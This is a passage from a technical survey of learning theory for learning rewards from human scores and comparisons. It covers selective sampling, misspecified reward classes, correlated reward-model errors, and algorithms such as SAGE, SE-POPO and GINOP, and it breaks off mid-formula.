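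### When only the labels cost something

In all these problems, the learner can learn about an uncertain response only by giving it. Selective sampling removes this constraint. As in CAL, inputs arrive from outside, but here they may come in the worst possible order. The learner predicts a label for each input, then decides whether to ask an expert for a noisy label, which is equally informative whatever the learner predicted.

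Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, give an algorithm called SAGE for this problem. For each input, SAGE compares the margin, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities of the two most likely labels, with an uncertainty Δ_t. This uncertainty is the greatest distance between the learner's current prediction and the prediction of any function that has stayed close to the learner's predictions on previously queried inputs. When functions predict probabilities directly, SAGE queries the label only if the margin is at most 2Δ_t.

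For example, if the predicted probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the margin is 0.4. With an uncertainty of 0.1, no plausible function could reverse the order, so SAGE doesn't query. With an uncertainty of 0.25, one could, so it does. Like CAL, SAGE queries only when the remaining disagreement could change the answer, but it also takes the size of that disagreement into account.

Suppose the true margin is above ε on every input and the class is finite. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, SAGE then has

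regret at most log|F| / ε, and label requests at most E · log|F| / ε².

With a million functions, a margin of 0.2 and an eluder dimension of 100, these expressions give 69 more mistakes than the best predictor makes and about 34,500 labels. The eluder dimension doesn't affect the regret, but it limits the number of labels much as it limits the number of wide rounds. SAGE queries an input with a true margin above ε only when the uncertainty at that input is above ε/4, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. If some inputs have smaller margins, the bound on labels also includes the number of those inputs, since even the true function barely separates their labels.

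Sekhari and colleagues also proved that any learner with low regret must, in some case, request a number of labels proportional to a version of the star number. In one of their constructions, with a million rounds and a thousand functions, any learner that requests fewer than a thousand labels has a regret of at least a thousand on some instance. A gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for classes whose star number is much smaller than their eluder dimension.

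That gap narrows if inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. A second algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues updates its rule for requesting labels only at the start of each epoch, and its bound on the number of labels uses the value function disagreement coefficient θ_val instead of the eluder dimension. For cut-offs on n points, this replaces n with a number of at most 2.

The same results also cover imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert through a sequence of decisions. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the algorithm performed as well as learners that always consult the expert, while making significantly fewer requests.

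*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) extends selective sampling to feedback that only compares two actions, and its bound on the number of queries again depends on the eluder dimension. Its conclusion suggests that θ_val could replace the eluder dimension when inputs are random, and conjectures that the query bound can be improved. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) also uses the eluder dimension, but to bound how far the final policy falls short of the best one.

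## Why must the true reward function belong to the class?

The proof of the optimistic learner's regret bound uses realizability in one step, where it bounds each round's loss by the width at the chosen response. That step can fail if the true reward function R is outside the confidence set, and R can be in the set only if it is in the class. The count of wide rounds is correct even without realizability, so the widths still shrink as they do in the proof, but they no longer bound the regret.

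### A line and one response that does not fit it

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each described by one feature x, the share of the response that consists of examples. Response A has x = 0, B has x = 1 and C has x = 0.5. The class contains all straight lines in x with values between 0 and 1. The true rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.9 for C. The only line that fits both A and B is 0.6 − 0.2x, which gives C a reward of 0.5, so no line fits all three.

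If scores contain no error, the outcome depends on the order in which the learner tries the responses. All three start with an upper value of 1. If the learner tries C first and gets 0.9, the only lines left are those whose values at A and B average 0.9, on which A's reward is at least 0.8. The learner then tries A and gets 0.6, which leaves the version space empty and at least shows that the class is wrong.

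If the learner tries A and then B, only one line is left in the version space. The width is 0 everywhere, and the line predicts 0.5 for C. The learner gives A from then on and loses 0.3 in every round, although the version space implies that it loses nothing. More rounds will not correct this, because every score it receives matches the line.

With noisy scores, the confidence set always contains the best-fitting line, so it can't become empty. But the learner now misses C whatever the order. On any line, C's value is the average of A's and B's, so C's upper value never exceeds the larger of theirs, and the optimistic learner gives C only in a tie. With a class of about a million evenly spaced lines, the margin β is 36.8 as before, and the width at A is at most 0.04 after 100,000 scores for A. The regret proof would limit the loss per round to 0.04 if the true reward function belonged to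 the class, but the actual loss is still 0.3.

No line ranks C first, so even the best line would have led the learner to A. In an example from Lattimore and colleagues, the class does contain a function that chooses well, but an optimistic learner still fails. Each response has two features, and every reward is within a small ε, here 0.01, of a linear function with weights ½ and −½. In the first half of the run, each prompt allows only one response, with features (0.01, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.01) in even rounds. The linear function gives these responses 0.005 and −0.005, but their actual rewards differ from it by 0.01 and are −0.005 and 0.005. The learner therefore estimates the weights as about −½ and ½, with the signs reversed.

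In the second half, every prompt allows a response with features (2, 1), whose reward is 0.5, and one with features (0, 0), whose reward is 0. The learner predicts −0.5 for the better one. If the first half was long enough, the bonus for uncertainty is too small to make up the difference, so the learner chooses the worse response and loses 0.5 in every remaining round, which is fifty times the misfit.

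Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm with a second bonus proportional to ε and to the influence of past scores on the new prediction. The regret over T rounds is then at most on the order of d√T log T + εT√(d log T). Computing this bonus requires the value of ε, and in 2019 they knew of no algorithm that achieved a similar bound without that value.

### Why classification can do without the assumption

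A classifier can be useful even if no classifier in the class is always right. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) states the usual goal for this case, which theorists call agnostic learning. For any distribution of inputs and labels, the learner must, with high probability, return a classifier whose error is at most ε above the lowest in the class. If the class has finite VC dimension, a passive learner can achieve this by choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on its data.

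Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford showed in 2006 that disagreement-based learning can be used for the same goal. Their algorithm A² removes classifiers cautiously enough that it very probably keeps the best one in the class. It can still safely skip labels outside the disagreement region. The remaining classifiers all predict the same label there, and although that label may now be wrong, the error counts equally against all of them and doesn't change which one has the lowest error.

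Dropping the assumption increases the number of labels needed. Let ν be the error of the best classifier in the class. Where two classifiers differ, one of them is wrong, so any classifier about as good as the best differs from it on at most a fraction of about 2ν of the inputs. If θ is the disagreement coefficient around the best classifier, the disagreement region then has probability at most about 2θν. To compare errors to within ε overall, the learner must estimate them inside the region to within ε/(2θν), which takes on the order of (2θν/ε)² labels. With θ = 2, ν = 5 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, that is on the order of 400 labels. Once ε is well below ν, the number of labels grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

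This approach works for classifiers because their error is averaged over inputs, so a rare input that they all get wrong does little harm, but a response that every reward function gets wrong can do far more.

For example, take 1,001 responses with x = 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The reward is 0.4 + 0.2x for all of them except the last, whose reward is 0 instead of 0.6. The line 0.4 + 0.2x predicts rewards well on average, with an error of about 0.0006. But its highest prediction is for the last response, so a learner that follows it chooses that response and loses about 0.6 in every round.

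A learner that keeps refitting the line soon finds that the last response is bad, but it doesn't find the good ones. A line is highest at one of its ends, so apart from ties the optimistic learner only ever gives the first or the last response. The first scores 0.4 on average and the last scores 0, so the fitted line slopes downwards. The learner settles on the first response and loses 0.2 per round, because a single bad response has lowered its predictions for all the good ones nearby.

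### How much misfit a linear class can tolerate

In these examples, the misfit is large at one response. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that a linear class may not be good enough even if it comes within a small ε of the true reward at every response.

Their construction is based on the class in which each function rewards only one of N responses. Every response has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −ε and ε. The linear function that uses response i's feature vector as its weights gives response i a reward of exactly 1 and every other response a reward within ε of 0. Such vectors exist whenever the number of features d is at least 8 ln N/ε².

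For the 10^470 texts of 100 word-pieces and ε = 0.1, about 866,000 features are enough. If the rewards were exactly linear in these features, at most 866,000 exact scores would determine every reward. If the linear fit can be off by up to 0.1, the learner must still search for one text among 10^470. The features are the same whichever text has the reward, so they don't help the learner find it.

Du and colleagues proved their result for tasks with H steps and two choices at each step, where only one final state has a reward. To find a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9, any learner needs on the order of min(S, 2^H, exp(dε²/16)) attempts, where S is the number of states. This holds even if the learner knows exactly where every choice leads. Random feature vectors work in the construction, so almost any choice of features makes this task hard.

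The result seemed to conflict with the eluder dimension of linear functions, which is small enough to allow efficient learning. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reconciled the two by showing that they apply to different values of ε√d. The hard construction requires ε√d to be at least √(8 ln N), which is 93 for the 10^470 texts. A learner can efficiently find a response within ¼ of the best if ε√d is at most 1/100. They explain that a few features can give a small error only if they contain information about the reward.

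Their algorithm uses a wider confidence set. After t exact scores, it keeps every linear function whose squared errors add up to at most ε²t, so the linear function closest to the truth always stays in the set. Each round, it tests the response where the width is largest. For feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, it needs at most m = 3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²)) tests to find a response within 2ε(1 + √m) of the best. With ten features and ε = 0.001, this means at most 345 tests and a loss of at most 0.04.

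Lattimore and colleagues obtained a slightly better guarantee from the optimal design, the small set of informative responses that SpannerGreedy also uses. If the learner scores the responses in a near-optimal design and fits a linear function, each prediction is a weighted sum of those scores, and the absolute weights add up to at most √(2d). Misfits of size ε in the scores can therefore shift a prediction by up to ε√(2d), and the misfit of the response being predicted adds up to another ε. The learner may overrate the response it chooses and underrate the best one, so it can lose up to 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

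They also proved that getting much more accuracy can take impractically many queries. For any tolerance δ above ε, there is a set of features for which every learner must query at least ½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) responses on average to guarantee a loss below δ. The table gives both results for ε = 0.01 and exact scores.

| Features d | Loss that a learner can guarantee | Scores that are enough for this | Scores that some features require for a loss below 0.02 |
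|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 49 | fewer than 1 (no useful bound) |
| 100 | 0.30 | 627 | at least 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 7,747 | at least 18 trillion |

With rewards between 0 and 1, a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.91 is almost useless, even though the linear function is never wrong by more than 0.01. The factor √d disappears if the goal is a low average error on the distribution that produced the learner's n samples. The expected squared error is then of order d/n + ε².

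With noisy scores, Lattimore and colleagues bound the regret over T rounds by a multiple of √(dT log(TN)) + εT√d log T. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round need not shrink towards zero. They show that no algorithm can avoid a term of this kind when the number of responses is comparable to T.

For text, ε is also likely to be large, because it is the largest misfit over all possible responses. If the best linear function is nearly perfect on all but a few strange texts, where it is off by 0.5, ε is 0.5 and these guarantees give no useful bound.

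### Good policies without good rewards

Although the learner only has to choose well, it is not enough to assume that the class contains the best policy. This assumption, called policy realizability, is weaker than reward realizability, because a class that contains the true reward function also provides the policy that this function ranks first. For a single prompt, the set of all responses is a policy class that must contain the best policy, so the assumption doesn't help the learner search.

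Du and colleagues found that a policy's simple form can be just as unhelpful. In one of their tasks with H steps, a linear function of d features picks the best choice in every state by a clear margin, yet any learner still needs on the order of min(2^H, 2^d) attempts. They contrast this with an earlier result by Wen and Van Roy for tasks without randomness, where polynomially many attempts are enough if a linear function predicts the value of every choice exactly.

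Li's thesis also drops policy realizability and requires the learner only to find the best policy in a given class. This goal can prevent the learner from using helpful structure. In tasks with coverability, for example, one distribution over situations covers, up to a constant factor, those that any policy reaches. Methods that learn values can use this property, but Li constructs a task with coverability in which every agnostic policy learner needs a number of samples exponential in the number of steps, even if it can restart from any situation it has already visited.

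### When no reward function exists

The method in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) learns from comparisons and assumes reward realizability. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. It queries people about a response only if these functions disagree noticeably on how much better or worse it is than a fixed reference response. If they nearly agree, it uses the value from any one of them. The proof that these values are accurate relies on the true reward function being in the set. If it isn't, the method can accept a wrong value without querying anyone.

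People's preferences may not come from any reward function. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, another 40 per cent in the order c, a, b, and the remaining 20 per cent in the order b, c, a. Each person is consistent. But a random person prefers a to b with probability 0.8, b to c with probability 0.6, and c to a with probability 0.6. A reward function that explained these majorities would have to score a above b, b above c, and c above a, which is impossible.

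A Bradley–Terry model will still fit a reward to such data. If people compare each pair equally often, a wins the most comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks a first. A learner that maximises this reward will always choose a, although 60 per cent of people prefer c to a.

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues replace the best response with the von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly randomized, that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time, counting identical responses as half a win. Such a policy always exists. In the example, it gives a with probability 0.2, b with 0.2 and c with 0.6, and people prefer its response to each fixed alternative exactly half the time.

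One way to find a von Neumann winner is to set up a game between two learners. In each round, both give a response, and the learner whose response the person prefers wins. A von Neumann winner is an equilibrium strategy of this game. If a task has several steps but preferences depend only on the final state, each learner can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may change.

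### Do reward models make the same mistakes?

No one can list all the neural networks that fit a set of human judgements, so researchers often train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If all the models share an error, they will agree on a wrong reward, just as the last surviving line gave the wrong reward for response C.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the models' scores alone cannot reveal such an error. Adding any pattern of differences between responses to their true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption.

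They then measured how much the errors of real reward models overlap. Their largest panel in this test had four models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models each wrote 32 candidate responses to every prompt, and the panel picked the one with the highest average score. A reward model from another family, Llama, served as the measure of true quality.

If n models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models would. By this measure, the four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of just over 0.5. The panel overrated its chosen response by less than a single DeBERTa model did (0.80 instead of 1.19 standardized units for one of the writers), but the quality lost compared with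 the best candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62.

These figures probably overstate the overlap. Afrin and Shihab show that any random error in the Llama model, which stands in for the truth, looks like an error that all the other models share. They avoid this problem in another test by using school mathematics problems, where the answer is either right or wrong. A panel of five reward models chose a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although the 32 candidate answers included a correct one for about 37 per cent. Using the panel's lowest score instead of its average is a common precaution against overrating, but it made no clear difference.

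Language models that are prompted to act as judges, but not trained as reward models, also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten such judges, using five open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of responses with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

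Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right far more often, with an average accuracy of 92 per cent on a subset of 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, across hundreds of models, that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Better models may therefore be wrong less often, while their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8.

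One likely source of shared errors among reward models is the base model they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) studies ten leading open reward models built on Gemma or Llama. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Neither answer is wrong, so this is evidence of a shared bias rather than a shared error, but it suggests that reward models trained from the same base model will tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the preference data.

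Shared errors also limit what a learner gains by asking for labels where its models disagree. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Gleave and Irving tried this in 2022 with ensembles of language reward models and did no better than by choosing labels at random. The ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to their error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model.

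## What changes when people compare two texts instead of scoring one?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons could reveal it. The same is true if the added constant varies from prompt to prompt. The learner doesn't need to know the constant, because it never affects which response is best, but leaving it undetermined breaks the optimistic method of the earlier sections.

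Suppose there are two responses, A and B, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the class contains every copy of a reward function shifted by a constant, as long as the copy stays in this range. After many comparisons, the learner has established that A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's. The confidence set still contains the function that gives A 0.2 and B 0, the function that gives A 1 and B 0.8, and every shift in between. The width at each response therefore stays at 0.8, and the regret proof would allow a loss of 0.8 in every round, even though the comparisons have already shown that A is the better response.

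The upper values also become useless. If a function in the set ranks a response first, we can shift the function up until that response's reward is 1, and the shifted function is also in the set. Every response that could be the best therefore has an upper value of 1, whether it is a strong candidate or a barely possible one.

Allowing each prompt its own constant also raises the eluder dimension to at least the number of prompts, because the rewards on earlier prompts never determine a reward on a new one.

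### The class of reward differences

All three problems disappear if the theory deals with differences instead of rewards. For each reward function f, define

Δf(x; a, b) = f(x, a) − f(x, b).

The difference class ΔF contains Δf for every f in F. A point is now a prompt with two responses, and any constant cancels.

For linear rewards, the difference Δf(x; a, b) = ⟨w, φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)⟩ is also linear in d features. A feature that describes only the prompt, such as prompt length, cancels in the subtraction, so the learner can't find its weight from comparisons and doesn't need it to compare responses to the same prompt. There are far more pairs than responses, but the bound on the eluder dimension of linear functions doesn't depend on the number of points. Subtracting feature vectors at most doubles their maximum norm, which affects the bound only through a logarithm.

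*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) builds the confidence set from log loss instead of squared error. Each comparison adds −log p to a function's loss, where p is the probability the function assigned to the person's choice. If f predicts that a beats b with probability 0.73, its loss increases by 0.31 when a wins and by 1.31 when b wins. The set contains all functions whose total loss is within a margin β of the lowest. The width of a pair, ω(a, b), is the most that any two functions in the set differ in their estimates of the reward difference between a and b. In the two-response example, this width shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate.

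The margin is much larger for comparisons than for scores. With a million reward functions, rewards between −5 and 5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula of Ben Yahmed and colleagues gives a margin of about 13,800 after 10,000 comparisons. The margin for scores between 0 and 1 was 18.4.

The learner can measure the size of a difference only because people are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues proved that if people always prefer the response with the higher reward, the best policy can be impossible to identify. This matters when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always produces a mediocre text, while another produces an excellent or a terrible one with equal chance. From perfectly consistent answers, the learner can rank the three texts but can't tell whether the mediocre text is worth more than the average of the other two. It can tell from how often people choose each text,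 provided it knows the curve that links reward differences to choice frequencies. If it doesn't know the curve, the best policy can again be impossible to identify, even when only two curves are possible. A learner that picks one text per prompt needs only the order of the texts.

### Comparisons as classification

Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so one could object that the earlier difficulties came from using scores, and that comparisons make the problem ordinary classification again. The input is a pair of responses, the label is the preferred one, and each reward function acts as a classifier that picks the response it rates higher. CAL and the disagreement coefficient θ then apply unchanged.

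Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, found a case where this works very well. A person chooses between two plans, each of which pays some amount in each of T periods. Under exponential discounting, a payment t periods away counts δ^t times its face value, so the only unknown is the person's discount factor δ, which is between 0 and 1. The person's choice depends on the sign of a polynomial in δ whose coefficients are the differences between the two plans' payments, and it flips at each root. For example, a person prefers 100 dollars next year to 90 dollars now only if their δ is above 0.9.

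Chase and Prasad chose a distribution of questions in which all T − 1 roots fall independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Two discount factors then give different answers when an odd number of roots lie between them. For factors a distance h apart, this has probability

r = (1 − (1 − 2h)^(T−1)) / 2.

Away from the ends of the range, the ball of radius r contains the factors within h of the true one. Its members disagree about a question if any root lies within h of the true factor. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 2h)^(T−1), which equals 2r, so θ is 2 for any number of periods. With two periods there is only one root, and the problem is finding a cut-off on the unit interval. The number of labels CAL needs grows with log T · log(1/ε), apart from smaller factors.

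This result depends on the specially built distribution, and Chase and Prasad found it unclear how to calculate θ for other distributions. They also showed that a learner does better if it can write its own questions. It asks whether the person would take 100 dollars next year or some amount b now, and searches for the b at which the answer changes. Ten answers locate δ to within 0.001, however many periods the plans have.

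### Disagreement-based learning of robot rewards

The approach can also work with neural networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, used it to learn rewards for simulated robots. Their method keeps a space of possible reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. Sample 16 reward networks from the current space.
2. Plan the robot's movements using the average of their rewards.
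3. Pair segments of the new movements with segments of older ones, and keep a pair only if the networks are sufficiently split over which is better.
4. Collect answers on ten such pairs, and remove the reward functions that conflict with them.

With Xie and colleagues' threshold, the method queries a pair only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest.

If a reward function had to match every answer, a single wrong answer would remove the true one, as in CAL. The method therefore lets each function conflict with a set number of answers per batch. If it allows for 30 per cent wrong answers, a function survives by matching at least seven of the ten answers in a batch. The true function stays in the space as long as no batch contains more than three wrong answers.

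Xie and colleagues tested this on six tasks, using a program that answered according to the true reward and flipping a share of its answers at random. In a walking task, planning with the true reward scored 473. With no answers flipped, their method scored 459 and a baseline built on the earlier PEBBLE system scored 444. With 30 per cent flipped, their method scored 417 and the baseline scored 277. In a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the baseline did slightly better than their method with no answers flipped (143 against 138) but far worse with 30 per cent flipped (43 against 111). In a separate test with no answers flipped, asking only about disputed pairs made learning faster.

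The method handles a fixed share of flipped answers in each batch better than it would handle Bradley–Terry noise. Under Bradley–Terry noise, if the two segments in every pair differed in reward by 1, each answer would be wrong with probability 0.27. More than three of the ten answers would then be wrong in about a quarter of batches, and the method would have about a 96 per cent chance of removing the true function within ten batches. Disputed pairs are often close in reward, which makes wrong answers even more likely.

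### Ranking most pairs correctly is not enough

For the case without false answers, Xie and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries that grows with the disagreement coefficient, the VC dimension and log(1/ε), as in classification. Also as in classification, the learned reward function is guaranteed to predict the person's choice with an error of at most ε on pairs drawn from some fixed distribution.

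A low error of this kind does little to identify the best response. Suppose we know the order of N responses from best to worst, except that one unknown response belongs at the top. There are N hypotheses, one for each response that could be the exception. Any two hypotheses agree on every pair that contains neither of the responses they put at the top, so they differ on fewer than 4/N of all pairs. For the 2.5 billion texts of two word-pieces, a hypothesis chosen without asking anyone to compare texts is wrong on fewer than two pairs in a billion.

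Finding the top response is as hard as finding the single rewarded text. When a comparison matches the known order, it rules out only the hypothesis that ranks the loser first. The learner may therefore need N − 1 comparisons, even if every answer is correct.

The discounting model avoids this problem because a single number, δ, determines every choice. With an accurate estimate of δ, a learner can value any plan, including plans that were not in its queries. The theorem behind the robot experiments assumes a fixed distribution of pairs, but the experiments departed from this assumption in a helpful way. Because the robot plans with the current rewards, new comparisons increasingly involve behaviour that those rewards favour.

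### Why lopsided comparisons carry little information

Treating comparisons as labels also discards how often each response wins. To use these win rates, the learner has to convert them back into reward differences. This is difficult when one response is much better than the other, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large differences. The curve is steepest at a difference of 0, where its slope is 1/4.

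Suppose rewards run from −5 to 5, and the learner is testing whether a response is worth 4 or 5. The table shows how the result depends on which other response it is compared with. The last column gives the number of comparisons after which the gap between the win rates for rewards of 4 and 5 is twice the standard error.

| Opponent's reward | Win rate if the response is worth 4 | Win rate if it is worth 5 | Comparisons needed |
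|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.988% | 99.995% | about 81,000 |
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 550 |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | about 19 |

Against the worst opponent, both versions of the response win almost every time, and only the rare upsets carry any information.

The usual measure of this problem is κ, the reciprocal of the curve's smallest slope over all pairs of responses. If rewards lie between −S and S, they can differ by as much as 2S, and κ grows like e^(2S). For rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5, but at S = 5 it is above 22,000. The range can be wide in practice, because a question with one correct answer may have responses that people almost never prefer.

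Earlier regret bounds are proportional to κ. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, several algorithms for comparisons with linear rewards have regret of order κd√T. With ten features and S = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 485 million rounds.

The ordinary eluder dimension does not remove the factor. Its bound for curved rewards contains the squared ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. This squared ratio is about 1,400 for single scores between −5 and 5, and about 30 million for the difference between two such scores.

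### Better opponents

The 2023 method of Wang and colleagues queries people only about responses whose rewards are in dispute. People compare each of these responses many times with the fixed reference response. The method averages their answers, converts the average into a reward difference by inverting the logistic curve, and passes this difference to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The number of human answers doesn't grow with the number of attempts the algorithm makes.

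It does grow with κ², which is about 485 million at S = 5. The reference is part of the problem. The method collects it by acting at random, so it will usually be poor, and good responses will beat it nearly every time, as in the first row of the table.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm that improves the opponent in stages. In each stage, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed opponent policy. The resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next stage.

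Within a stage, SE-POPO optimizes the win rate against the current opponent instead of the reward. Its optimism is also about win rates, as it favours reward functions under which the resulting policy would often beat the opponent. People's answers measure win rates directly, so this part of the analysis never divides by a small slope.

The learner must still turn a good win rate into a good reward. Chen and colleagues proved that if a response y is at most 1 better than its opponent y′, then

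R(y*) − R(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where y* is the best response and R_max is the width of the reward range, or 2S. Under the condition, y wins at most 73 per cent of the time. If y* is much better than the opponent, it wins nearly always, so the gap in win rates is large, and the loss of reward can't exceed R_max anyway. If y* is only a little better than the opponent, the comparison takes place where the curve is still steep.

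Early opponents are too weak to meet this condition. But a policy whose win rate against a weak opponent is close to the best possible must earn at least a constant amount more reward than that opponent. Each stage therefore raises the opponent's reward by at least that amount, so about R_max stages are enough.

The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is then of order d · R_max⁷ · log|F| / ε², apart from logarithmic factors. R_max⁷ is smaller than κ² at R_max = 10 (10 million against 485 million) but larger at R_max = 5 (78,000 against about 23,000). These figures ignore constants, but the new bound seems to help mainly when the reward range is wide. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features of the prompt and the two responses, though an appendix extends it to more general classes.

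Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on Llama-3-8B-SFT, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human judges. They compared it with two variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Iterative DPO adds no exploration bonus, while XPO adds one based on rewards. The next section explains when greedy learners like iterative DPO can succeed.

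After three rounds of training, the win rates on new prompts from the training distribution were 73.3 per cent for SE-POPO, 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark that uses a different judge and corrects for length, they scored 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. The gains over DPO under the training judge are small, and the two exploring methods, SE-POPO and XPO, wrote somewhat longer answers than DPO.

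In another test, using iterative DPO, Chen and colleagues varied only the opponent, drawing the second response from either the current policy or the initial model. The resulting policies beat the initial model 91.2 and 89.4 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap is modest, but a win rate against a weak model gives little information about how close a policy is to the best one, for the same reason that comparisons with a weak opponent gave the learner little information.

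### Localising the eluder dimension

Better opponents reduce the effect of κ by changing which comparisons people make, and a more careful analysis can also tighten how κ enters the regret bound. A learner faces errors on nearly flat parts of the logistic curve mostly early on, when its estimates are still far from the truth, so κ should matter for a limited number of rounds and not multiply the whole regret.

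Bakhtiari and colleagues pursued this idea for learners that see costs directly. They measure a rival function's error by its excess loss, which is its expected log loss minus that of the true function. In an eluder list at scale ω, each response has a rival whose excess loss totals at most ω on the earlier responses and exceeds ω on that response. The ordinary eluder dimension allows every scale ω ≥ ε, while the localised eluder dimension allows only scales between ε and an upper limit σ.

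An argument much like the one for wide rounds shows that the chosen response has an excess loss above σ in at most (4β/σ + 1) · E_σ rounds, where E_σ is the localised dimension at scale σ. For logistic models with linear scores, setting σ to 1/(4κ) keeps the localised dimension at order d log(1/ε), with no factor of κ. This choice adds a separate term of about 16κβ · E_σ, which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

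This definition of the localised dimension replaced an earlier one, whose analysis contained a mistake. Bakhtiari and colleagues had first restricted the class to functions close to the truth at every response. They then had to count the rounds in which the learner's function lay outside this restricted class, but their proof counted only the rounds in which the function was wrong about the response the learner chose.

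Ben Yahmed and colleagues explain in an appendix why the two counts differ. If a learner is wrong about a response it never chooses, nothing corrects the error. The learner's function can then stay outside the group in every round, so the term that was supposed to be small can grow in proportion to T.

The corrected paper thanks Marc Abeille, one of Ben Yahmed's co-authors, for pointing out "a serious error". Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe and criticise only the original definition. The new definition limits the scale of the errors instead of restricting the class, so it requires only a count of errors at responses the learner chose.

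### Choosing both responses together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues built κ's treatment into the dimension itself and applied it to comparisons. Their algorithm, GINOP, first fits a reward function f̂ by minimizing the log loss. It then chooses the pair of responses with the largest value of

f̂(a) + f̂(b) + ω(a, b).

The first two terms favour pairs with high predicted rewards. The width ω(a, b) favours pairs whose difference is uncertain and is zero when a and b are the same response.

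Suppose the predicted rewards of A, B and C are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, and the widths are 0.3 for A with B and 1.0 for both pairs that include C. Choosing A and B gives a total of 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 4.1, compared with 4.0 for choosing A twice and 3.5 for choosing A and C. GINOP therefore selects A and B for people to compare. Once the width of that pair falls below 0.2, it selects A twice. Comparing A with itself provides no information, but none is needed, because no function in the confidence set then ranks B or C above A.

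Regret in this setting is the best reward minus the average reward of the two responses, since the person sees both. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that the regret in a round is at most ω(a, b), the width of the chosen pair. Let a* be the best response. GINOP preferred (a, b) to (a*, b), so

f̂(a*) − f̂(a) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, b).

Swapping a and b gives the matching inequality for f̂(a*) − f̂(b). If the true function is in the confidence set, the real advantage of a* over a exceeds the predicted one by at most ω(a*, a), and the same holds for b with ω(a*, b). When we add these inequalities, the widths involving a* cancel, and the regret is at most ω(a, b). As with scores, the learner can have large regret only on a pair whose comparison will be very informative.

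To add up the widths, Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a locally sensitive eluder dimension. In an eluder list at scale ε, each rival has a total excess log loss of at most ε² on the earlier pairs. At its own pair, the squared error in its predicted difference, multiplied by the logistic curve's slope at the true difference, must exceed ε². An error on a lopsided pair therefore counts for less, because the slope there is small. For small errors, excess log loss is roughly proportional to this same product, so the two conditions measure error in nearly the same way, with no large conversion factor. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d log(1/ε), with no factor of κ.

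With E as this dimension and N as the covering number of the class's losses, the resulting regret is of order

√(E · T · log N / s) + κE² log N,

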